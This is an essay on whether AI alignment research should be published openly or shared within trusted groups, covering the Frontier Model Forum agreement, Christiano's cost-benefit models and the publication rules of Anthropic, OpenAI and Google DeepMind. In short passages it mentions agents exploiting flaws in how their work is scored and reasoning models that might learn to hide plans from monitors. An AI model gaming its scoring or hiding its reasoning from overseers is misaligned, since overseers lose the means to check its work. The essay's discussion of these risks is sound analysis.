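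An access list controls only who learns the insights, but Soares also wanted people to promise not to use them. This requirement would exclude many of the people best placed to contribute. Anthropic, for example, was a leading publisher of interpretability research in 2023 but was also training frontier models, so its interpretability team could hardly have made the promise unless it kept its findings from the rest of the company.

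One commenter replied that Soares pictured interpretability as a search for a few big insights. If it is more like software, the commenter argued, it improves because thousands of people use it, complain and fix small things, and a closed network would lose most of those people. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could easily look inside their own models.

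There was also little enthusiasm for running such a network. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022) had already proposed an online hub for work that was not obviously safe to publish, partly to help independent researchers who had found something worrying and had no trusted colleagues to tell. Anyone could submit a question, a paper or code, but readers would need approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive material. Its author consulted about a dozen people in the field, who thought the hub might be useful if it took off, but none was keen to do the work of connecting researchers who could not see each other's submissions. The author also came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway.

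### Deciding paper by paper

In April 2023 two researchers suggested a test for interpretability papers that authors could apply without a new institution. Authors should compare how much a result helps alignment with how much it could help capabilities. They should publish the result widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, but first show it to a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

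The two researchers suggested how to tell these cases apart. A fundamental insight into how networks work is riskier, because it might change how people design or train them. Methods that only detect something inside a model are less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. They also ranked ways of sharing by audience: a private document, then a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint and a conference paper. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community, so a forum post may deliver much of it without reaching many capability researchers, although posts can spread unexpectedly.

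They worried about two kinds of error. Researchers who have published five minor results without harm may wrongly conclude that a major one will be fine too, even though a few papers probably account for most of the good and most of the harm. Beginners may worry so much that they publish nothing, although a first project is very unlikely to be dangerous.

The test is hardest to apply in the most important cases. The two researchers thought better interpretability tools would probably help alignment and capabilities in rough proportion. If so, comparing the two effects gives much the same result for a weak tool as for a powerful one, and authors have to rely on their view of AI progress in general. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers they asked for comments, suggested that it is often better not to do work that would be too risky to publish. Neel Nanda, whom they also asked, agreed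 that the choice of project matters more than the choice of audience. He thought authors should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models, rather than try to trace every indirect effect.

### Other people's hazards

Trusted groups also need a rule for whether members may publicly dispute an idea they were told in confidence. For example, a colleague might ask you to keep an idea private because she thinks it could speed up AGI, while you think it is obviously wrong and want to write a public post explaining why.

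One alignment researcher argued that if someone tells you an idea is dangerous, you should keep quiet about it even if you think it is harmless. Nobody knows whose view of AI risk is closest to the truth, and the correct view may look silly to most people in the field. If everyone repeats whatever they consider harmless, either dangerous ideas will get out or people will confide only in those who already agree with them. The researcher made an exception for anything you already knew or later discovered for yourself, because otherwise a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning an ordinary subject, such as birds, by telling you it was hazardous.

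The same researcher admitted that the exception is imperfect. Someone who has heard the idea may drift towards research that leads to it and sincerely believe that they found it alone. A commenter suggested a time limit instead, under which someone who would have had the idea themselves within a week keeps quiet for a week. That is fairer, but it requires people to estimate how long they would have taken to have the idea, which they cannot observe.

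Deferring in this way makes it safer to confide in people, which trusted groups cannot work without. But it also protects bad ideas from criticism. A mistaken theory that its inventor considers dangerous would circulate in private, and the people who could refute it would have promised not to discuss it publicly. Thomas Kwa's experience at MIRI suggests that this happens. An outsider's criticism came late there because the team had been reluctant to share. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the promise but let the sceptic take the idea to one or two outside experts whom both people trust.

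### What frontier developers share with each other

Frontier developers now have a working arrangement for sharing some unpublished information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and the ability to act autonomously.

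Members have used it to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, among other things, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish.

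Like Soares's network, the agreement restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, testing models and improving safeguards. Unlike the members of Soares's network, these companies are all trying to build more capable models. Engineers who have read a report cannot forget it, even if their company promises not to use it for that purpose. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" after the first year but gives no figures, and the agreement is not public.

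It is also mainly an agreement about dangers. *On closed-door AI safety research* welcomed the inclusion of autonomy but noted that, judging by public information in 2025, the companies had not committed to sharing methods for dealing with it, such as alignment techniques. The improved safety protocols in the 2026 update suggest that the companies do share some solutions. Still, a developer with a new training method that makes models more honest and more capable would have no clear duty to tell the others. The same essay quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to spread informally.

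Competition law may discourage developers from sharing more, since cooperation between rivals can break it. The Forum says its procedures comply with the law. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to clarify how the law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. A supporter quoted by Senator Schiff's office (2026) argued that the bill would remove an excuse for companies not to coordinate on threats. Google also backed the bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

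OpenAI was less convinced that companies needed new protection. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that in September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with the other two companies on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The three were also discussing an industry body to set standards. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had recently accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A trusted group of market leaders can look like a cartel to outsiders, particularly if it shares results that also make models more capable.

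Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough. The Schiff–Banks bill's sponsors say it is about sharing information on threats, so it might do little for a company that wanted to give its rivals a new alignment method.

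## Publishing by default: the case for open alignment research

Publishing by default avoids two problems with sharing research only within a trusted group, which has to decide whom to admit and works only while its members keep their promises. Nobody has written a standard statement of the case for publishing by default. Most of the case comes from essays and forum exchanges in 2023, when ChatGPT was at most about a year old and interpretability could explain only small parts of a network.

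### A method protects only the systems it reaches

Developers can't apply an alignment method they have never heard of. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay against self-censorship, criticizes researchers for keeping their work from the people who build the most advanced systems. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive.) One commenter divided the job into three parts: solving alignment, getting every frontier developer to adopt the solution, and making sure nobody later builds an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubted that a small group in Berkeley or London that talked to no one could do the first, and was certain it could not do the other two.

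Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a new method would halve the risk at any company that used it. If one company keeps the method to itself, the four risks add up to 3.5% instead of 4%. If all four use it, they add up to 2%. Publication might also speed up all four developers and leave less time for other precautions, but secrecy would be the better choice only if this raised each developer's risk by more than 75%, from 0.5% to above 0.875%. This calculation assumes that all four adopt the method once it is published, though some might ignore it.

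Sending the method privately to all four companies, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, would give up most of the protection that secrecy offers, because frontier developers are best able to exploit a capability side effect. It would also leave out universities, smaller companies and anyone who trains a powerful model later.

### Mistakes that outsiders find

Bostrom's point that developers can easily deceive themselves about safety applies to alignment methods too, and outsiders can help to show which ones work. Interpretability offers a recent example. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to preferring work that it could test on today's models against a concrete safety goal. He drew on Anthropic's research into a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested.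 In that research, activation steering, a simple technique that pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction, had worked better than more complex methods. Because Anthropic shared this finding, a competitor's safety team could learn from it.

Researchers can get criticism without publishing to everyone, however. James Payor, who thought in 2023 that people overestimated the benefits of publishing, preferred to keep most work within a single research group and hold invitation-only workshops. A dozen well-chosen readers would probably catch most of the errors in a proof or an experiment, but they would be less likely to supply what Nanda's team got from Anthropic, a comparison made for someone else's purposes. Payor also had no good answer for independent researchers and small organisations. Payor considered something like the online hub proposed in 2022, perhaps with a legal promise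 not to use the work for capabilities, but could not quite picture it working.

### A small part of a large field

Defenders of openness also think that safety researchers are too few, and too little concerned with raw performance, to speed up the whole field by much. Paul Christiano, whose early work helped to establish training on human feedback, put numbers on this. His model, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) adapts to single publications, has three quantities:

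- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster) as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much these people speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month.

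The harm from side effects, as a share of the good that safety research does, is then A × B × C. Christiano guessed 1% or 10% for A and 10% for B, and put the product at 1% to 10%, which implies C is about 10. After allowing for other things that drive progress, such as better chips and experience with products, he settled on about 1%. He thought safety research would lose far more if researchers avoided side effects altogether. If they ruled out 30% of all safety topics, their output would fall by more than 30%, because they would crowd into the topics that remained.

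Another participant in the 2023 debates agreed that almost no individual makes a noticeable difference to capabilities, but guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of progress by around 10%. Christiano's figures for A and B imply that all existential safety researchers together add 1% at most. Both figures are guesses, but the difference between them is the crux, because if C is 10, a 10% speed-up cancels all the good the research does.

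Conjecture argued in a post that even small contributions are dangerous because progress is roughly exponential, so a little extra now has large effects later. Critics replied that this misreads exponential growth. If capabilities double every year, an idea that makes systems 10% more capable overnight speeds up progress by log₂ 1.1 years, or about 50 days. Every later milestone arrives about 50 days sooner, however early the idea came. One critic granted that the argument might hold if growth were faster than exponential. Another pointed out that the "small" step in Conjecture's graph shortened the time left before catastrophe by between a third and a half.

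Interpretability research seemed to have contributed especially little to capabilities. One safety researcher claimed in 2023 that it had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and challenged others to name one major advance that depended on it. Others pointed to Hungry Hungry Hippos and Hyena, two network designs that drew on interpretability research. The researcher who made the claim wanted people to settle such questions by measuring a method's effects on a safety test and on general accuracy, and comparing the two.

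A more serious objection is that published alignment research had not advanced capabilities only because its tools were poor. An interpretability researcher who signed as Lucius thought that real alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who could do that could probably also improve capabilities enormously. Payor described a cycle in which researchers understand a network a little better, someone uses that understanding to design a larger or more complicated one, and the researchers have to start again.

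Opinion had not shifted much by 2025. In an exchange that year, another defender of interpretability still saw little sign that it had helped capabilities. The designers of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, developed it by looking for computations that could run in parallel. The defender suggested that studying individual neurons to advance capabilities is like trying to manage an economy by befriending a random group of citizens. The defender expected that interpretability might produce some capability insights once it really worked, though less efficiently than direct work on capabilities. An opponent worried about capability researchers reading the papers and having "lightbulbs go off". The past record is a weaker guide to the approach Nanda described in 2025, since methods that prove useful on current models are probably also easier for capability researchers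 to pick up.

### Telling people what models can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that some information is worth sharing even though it plainly bears on capabilities. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, but spoke only for himself. He wanted evaluators to publish the tasks they set for language model agents (systems that use a language model to carry out a job in many steps), the results, and an account of where the agents succeed and fail. He also favored sharing small improvements in an agent's design if evaluators could not easily separate them from the results.

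Christiano's main reason for sharing was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A developer may guard a model badly, or assume it cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI can visibly do. Christiano believed a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. The people pushing capabilities hardest already know their models well from daily use, so publication mostly informs everyone else. Progress also depends on money, chips and trained staff, which limits how much any one kind of information can speed it up.

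Christiano's second argument was about timing. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models and far less on agents, which left many easy improvements to agents that somebody would eventually make. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would use up some of these improvements and so slow later progress by half a day. A later day might be worth two present ones, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and politicians would be paying attention. The net effect would then be −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. He thought a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days was plausible, which puts the net effect between −1 and +0.8. He was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good or bad, and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding it up as a way to improve safety.

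Christiano was relaxed about agents partly because he expected them to work in steps that people could follow. In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Oliver Habryka objected that developers would instead train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make them hard to check. Developers have since relied heavily on this kind of training. Christiano had also thought agents might become about as useful as people before they began to exploit flaws in how their work is scored, but they began doing so sooner. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so the main argument does not depend on agents being safe.

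Many of their colleagues agreed. In September 2023 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether it should fund better measurements of what language models can do. Thirty replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea, although 11 had felt torn at first. A critic pointed out that the survey was not anonymous and came from someone with much influence over the field's funding, so opinion may have been less one-sided.

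One mathematical model of a race between developers also gives some theoretical support for openness. Over a middle range of conditions, keeping capabilities private was more dangerous than revealing them. Revealing them was more dangerous only when extra investment was very likely to decide the winner. The model is therefore less reassuring for anyone who thinks the first company to build a superhuman system will win everything.

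All this applies only partly to alignment research. Test results mostly help people judge how worried to be, but a new training method also gives them a way to build something.

### Ideas abandoned out of fear

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 essay on self-censorship, distinguishes three ways to slow AI down. Governments can impose rules on everyone, developers can agree to stop together, or worried individuals can withdraw by leaving the field, avoiding certain topics or not publishing. The essay is about individual withdrawal, which its author thought slows AI down slightly and does a lot of damage to alignment research. Building an aligned general intelligence requires knowing how to build a general intelligence, so the most promising alignment ideas will have capability side effects. A researcher who avoids every idea with such side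 effects avoids the ones most likely to succeed.

The essay's author suggested in the discussion that fear also distorts judgement, because people dread making things worse more than they look forward to making them better. They readily believe that one paper might indirectly hasten disaster, but doubt equally indirect benefits.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged people to analyse the risks of their work before publishing it. Its author later added a note withdrawing much of that advice and reporting that their determination never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had held back their own progress. Nobody knows how common this is, because abandoned ideas rarely leave a record. MIRI noticed the same fear among its staff in 2018 but concluded that the solution was more privacy.

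Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the most careful reply to the essay. He disliked its mocking title but agreed with several of its points, including that alignment researchers work better and faster when they share information freely. He thought it overlooked a common situation in which silence does little damage. A researcher may have an idea that, if correct, everyone will have to discover on the way to AGI. The researcher can keep it private, go on thinking about it, and publish the safety work that depends on it once somebody else has announced the idea. Byrnes said he did this all the time. He published other things when the benefits seemed to outweigh the harms, but he found these decisions stressful and never knew whether he had made the right one.

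The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines altogether. That goes too far because, as Byrnes pointed out, some actions speed AI up a great deal for very little benefit to safety, and nobody can recognise them without thinking about timelines. But judging case by case leaves each decision to one anxious person, and the essay's point about fear applies to that person. A rule of publishing by default would at least let them stop worrying about ordinary results.

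### Recruits and beginners

Published alignment research attracts people to the field. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued in 2023 that most people who can do technical alignment work can also do capability work, and that academics will publish one or the other. Some of the mathematician's students had already moved into alignment. Colleagues who were writing conference papers on computer vision might follow if the problems were interesting or prestigious. They would probably choose topics that also helped capabilities, but that would still be better than their current work.

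Secrecy can also make a group less visible. One commenter on the self-censorship essay thought that MIRI, one of the first groups to work on AI safety, no longer led the conversation, partly because it had published little of significance in the AI field since the mid-2010s. Another replied that MIRI had made a reasonable bet on research over communication and had lately been publishing much more.

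Payor thought this sort of recruitment could easily backfire. He admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which traces how small parts of a language model produce its output, but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful" because it also inspired people to design better networks. Nanda thought drawing many researchers into interpretability could be hugely beneficial. They disagreed about who responds to a good paper. Capability research has far more people and money, so even a paper that appeals mostly to safety researchers may end up with more readers who work on capabilities.

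The case for publishing by default is strongest for beginners. Commenting on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, Nanda said that newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", and that the anxiety drives some of them away. Even asking a senior researcher to approve a first project can be intimidating enough to stop someone from writing at all. The post's author objected that publication is irreversible. Nanda replied that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible too, and that the likely size of the harm is what matters. Another commenter, who thought the alignment field had done serious damage by accelerating AI, agreed with Nanda about beginners but worried more about experienced people who had made real headway on general intelligence.

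This leaves open what those experienced people should do. The post's author also feared s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and suspected that a partly successful alignment method might make them worse. Such a method could do harm even if it never made a model more capable.

### What defenders of openness would still hold back

Few of these people would publish everything. After withdrawing much of the advice in *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, its author still thought it right to withhold work that blatantly advances capabilities. A commenter who supported Christiano on publishing evaluations wanted great care with anything that might leak capability secrets. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out transcripts and details of its agents. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more,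 but he also held that small groups should not act alone against the consensus about a risk. He said that majority opposition in a relevant community would make him more sceptical about sharing.

One strong supporter of publishing interpretability research accepted an exception for specific dangers. A physicist who sees how a particular result on nuclear fission could lead to a bomb has good reason to withhold it, but withholding physics in general because it might somehow help build a bomb achieves almost nothing. By this test, a researcher would need to explain how a result could improve a model before withholding it.

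Someone then asked the same supporter about a tool that could explain an entire network, circuit by circuit, in terms anyone could understand. The supporter was no longer sure it should be public. The main benefit of publishing interpretability research is that it helps others make progress, and such a tool would leave little progress to be made.

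## Publishing safety work and holding back capability work: what frontier developers say

Most defenders of open alignment research would still withhold work that plainly advances capabilities. Frontier developers routinely make a similar exception. Anthropic has explained its practice most fully. OpenAI has given its reasons one decision at a time, and much of the public information about Google DeepMind's rules comes from its own scientists.

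### Anthropic's three kinds of research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, such as by making language models more efficient. Anthropic generally does not publish this work because it does not want to advance "the rate of AI capabilities progress". Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science, which includes interpretability, tests whether those methods work. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to the blue team in a security exercise, which builds the defences, and alignment science to the red team, which looks for holes in them.

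Anthropic stated a publication rule only for capabilities research. It wrote that it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research, but it did not promise to publish all of it. How a project is classified therefore matters, and the categories overlap. Anthropic counts better algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as capabilities research, but it counts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as alignment capabilities research. If a researcher trying to make a model more honest found a way to run RLHF with half as many human judgements, the discovery would fit both categories, and Anthropic gave no rule for choosing between them.

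### Training that makes a model safer and easier to sell

RLHF shows why alignment capabilities are the hard case, because a paper on it teaches developers how to make a model both refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a request for a soup recipe with a list of other questions about soup. To turn the model into an assistant, a developer has it write several answers to each request and asks people which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model to predict these preferences and adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. If the people comparing answers rate dangerous ones lower, the language model learns to refuse dangerous requests. If they also prefer working code and clear recipes, it learns to follow instructions, which is what customers pay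 for.

Anthropic knew that people disputed whether RLHF counted as safety research, and argued that it did. Later safety methods grew out of RLHF, including Constitutional AI, which replaces some of the human feedback with feedback from an AI model that follows written principles. RLHF also makes models more honest and more willing to accept correction, so they can help with alignment research. Anthropic added that when alignment work makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in safety.

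That last argument is awkward for a company that withholds research to avoid speeding up AI. RLHF attracts other developers largely because it also makes models more capable. Anthropic itself has cited Constitutional AI, one of its best-known alignment methods, as an early example of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback.

Publishing the method may still have been right, since it protects only the systems that use it. But publishing it means that Anthropic's rule depends mainly on the purpose of the research. This makes the rule easy to apply, because researchers usually know why they started a project, while few can predict what a competitor will do with the result. The drawback is that readers can use a result for purposes other than the one that motivated the research.

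### OpenAI's reasons, from the Charter to o1

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter contains no commercial reason for publishing less. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it cited concerns about misuse.

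By March 2023, OpenAI's reasons for withholding information had changed. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and design, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. It also released a long account of GPT-4's risks and its efforts to reduce them, so it divided published from unpublished work much as Anthropic did.

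OpenAI did not say which of the missing details were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable. Keeping GPT-4's parameter count private, for example, would do little to prevent misuse such as fraud. It could slow other developers or protect OpenAI's business, because a rival could use the number to decide how much computing power to buy. OpenAI planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

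OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning is harder to judge. The model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning. It hoped to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was, for example, trying to manipulate someone. For this to work, the model had to write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as well.

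The monitoring argument has some force. If everyone could read the reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to make it presentable, and a model that learns to write presentable reasoning may also learn to leave out its plans. This is a reason to hide the text from the general public, but it does not explain why alignment researchers elsewhere could not study large samples under an agreement. Competition does, because a rival that obtained the samples could train its own model to imitate them, though rivals soon had reasoning models of their own.

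### Google DeepMind's publication review

Some of the best evidence about Google DeepMind comes from *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), which explains why Carlini was moving to Anthropic after seven years at Google. Carlini studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, and he thinks research on such flaws should be open by default. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the years, and that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his way through regardless of the rules. He blamed the leadership and praised his immediate managers. He shared the details of his complaints with colleagues but not with the public.

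A month later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes two of the changes, a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. Researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

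Google DeepMind responded that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws, but gave the affected firms a chance to fix the flaws before publication.

Carlini had trouble publishing even though he worked on security, so the scientists were not describing a rule that releases safety work and withholds capability work. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers have still continued to publish, including Nanda, who wrote about his team's new approach to interpretability later in 2025. The review seems to have made publication slower and more tiring, and a researcher less stubborn than Carlini might have given up on some papers.

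### The rules in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 statement was still on its website in 2026. The company gave a newer account of what it keeps private in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It wrote that it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic was instead giving outside evaluators deep access to its information and letting them publish their conclusions. A team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

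This account suggests that it is harder than it may seem for a developer to publish its safety work while keeping its capability work private. Evidence that a model is safe often includes details of how the developer trained it, and a rival could learn from those details. The 2023 categories sort research projects reasonably well, but they are less helpful for a report on a particular model's risks, because such a report draws on work from all of them.

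Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason in a letter to a committee of British MPs that December and added that the information was highly commercially sensitive. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

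Anthropic's wording has changed slightly since 2023, when it said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress, which would include its own. In 2026 it said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The change may only reflect context, since Anthropic was explaining a research programme in 2023 and a set of redactions in 2026. Still, the later wording more accurately describes what a company achieves by keeping a method secret while using it.

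*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out a new list of principles for OpenAI in April 2026, neither repeated nor withdrew the Charter's forecast about publishing less. Altman promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its operating principles changed. He also wanted as many people as possible to have powerful AI, to prevent a few companies from controlling it, but he wrote about access to AI systems, not to the methods for building them. In hindsight, he considered the worry about releasing GPT-2 misplaced, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from the results.

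Google DeepMind does not appear to have published its review rules, so it is hard to tell whether they have changed since 2025. The competitive pressure its scientists described has increased. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the laboratory had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic and had repeatedly missed release dates for a major model. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was becoming chairman, and some engineers expected the laboratory to lose part of its independence from the rest of Google. A Google spokesperson said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. A laboratory trying to catch up has a strong commercial reason to guard its remaining advantages.

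### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts the developers' statements by date and reason. "Slowing others" includes slowing AI progress in general, and "possibly" marks a mention of safety that is too vague to classify.

| Statement | Slowing others | Preventing misuse | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Anthropic on capabilities research, early March 2023 | Yes | No | No |
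| OpenAI on GPT-4, mid-March 2023 | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| OpenAI on o1's reasoning, 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's scientists on its review, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic on safety information, October 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| White on the redactions, December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

The two earliest statements don't mention commercial advantage, but all the later ones do. Developers may have become more commercial or only more candid. OpenAI also had less to protect in 2018, because the AI business was worth far less then.

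White's letter gives two reasons for the same redactions, and both can be sincere. An outsider can tell which one governs a company's decisions only by finding cases where the two would lead to different choices.

A laboratory's motive for withholding research can determine which findings it publishes. If it discovered an inexpensive way to make models more honest that would also win it customers, it would publish the method if it cared mainly about safety, but not if it cared mainly about market share. Once a paper is withheld, however, the effect on its would-be readers is the same whatever the motive. *Chinchilla* was DeepMind's 2022 work on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. The forum post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* describes its publication as regrettable and urges DeepMind to publish less research that advances capabilities. Someone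 with that view could welcome a six-month embargo even if Google imposed it purely for profit.

### What a developer does with a withheld method

One thing to look at is whether the developer uses the method itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and discovers a training method that would save anyone three months. It has three options:

| What the leader does | When the most advanced model arrives | Leader's advantage |
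|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method and uses it | 3 months sooner | 6 months |
| Keeps it secret and uses it | 3 months sooner | 9 months |
| Keeps it secret and does not use it | No change | 6 months |

If a company keeps a method secret but uses it to build its own models, it withholds the method from a rival but gives the world no extra time to prepare for the most advanced model. A company that wanted above all to slow AI down would not use the method at all.

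The effect is different for a company that is behind. If the follower discovers the method and publishes it, the leader will use it too, and the most advanced model will arrive three months early. If the follower uses it in secret, that model will arrive when it would have anyway, and the follower will narrow its gap with the leader from six months to three. Secrecy therefore slows progress at the frontier compared with publishing, at least until the leader responds to the competition by working faster.

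The same rule can therefore have different effects as a company's position changes. Anthropic said openly in 2023 that it uses its capabilities research to improve the models it studies. However, after training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it chose to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. This restraint meant giving up an early start in the market, so it is better evidence of a wish not to speed up AI than secrecy about methods would be. By August 2026, Nolan was naming Anthropic among the companies that had overtaken Google. A company in that position does little to slow progress at the frontier if it keeps its methods secret but still uses them.

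The kind of result a company withholds is also evidence of its motive. If Google DeepMind held back papers because its own models came off badly, protecting its reputation is a good explanation. Concern about misuse and the wish to slow rivals don't explain it convincingly, because a competitor learns little about building a better model from another model's low score. The six-month embargo is weaker evidence. A fixed delay suits a company protecting a commercial advantage, since such advantages fade with time, but it would also suit one that simply wanted to slow competitors.

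Before he joined Anthropic, Carlini had the impression that it did not publish its work on model training and product design because it did not consider that work research. It did publish safety work, because everyone needs to be safe and nobody should compete on safety. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since its rivals can use the results to improve their own products. But publishing also benefits Anthropic by attracting recruits and building its reputation. Carlini acknowledged that he had received assurances that others might not get, and he advised against ever trusting a company completely.

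A more demanding test is whether a developer would share its secrets with a careful competitor. OpenAI promised something close to this in its Charter, which says that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came near to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Keeping that promise would mean giving a rival OpenAI's best methods when they were worth most, which OpenAI would have no commercial reason to do. Altman's 2026 principles are less specific. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds.

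An evaluator with access to the withheld material can judge more directly whether a developer's stated reasons justify withholding it. METR read both the full and redacted versions of a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic and found that, on balance, the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not using those reasons to hide others, but it does not show which of them mattered most to the company.

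### The developers' best reply

Anthropic's 2023 essay answers well the complaint that a sincere company would not use the methods it withholds. The company argued that much safety research requires frontier models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods do not work on small models. One of Anthropic's examples is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to show this convincingly, and Anthropic expected that only research on large models could do so.

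If this is right, the most cautious developers need capable models, so they need capability research. Publishing that research would speed up everyone else without helping the cautious developers learn more from their own models. If they left it unused, they would fall further behind and end up studying systems that no longer resemble the dangerous ones. Using a method while keeping it secret is then a reasonable compromise, and it is what a company sincerely worried about AI progress would do. Anthropic admitted that this was a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

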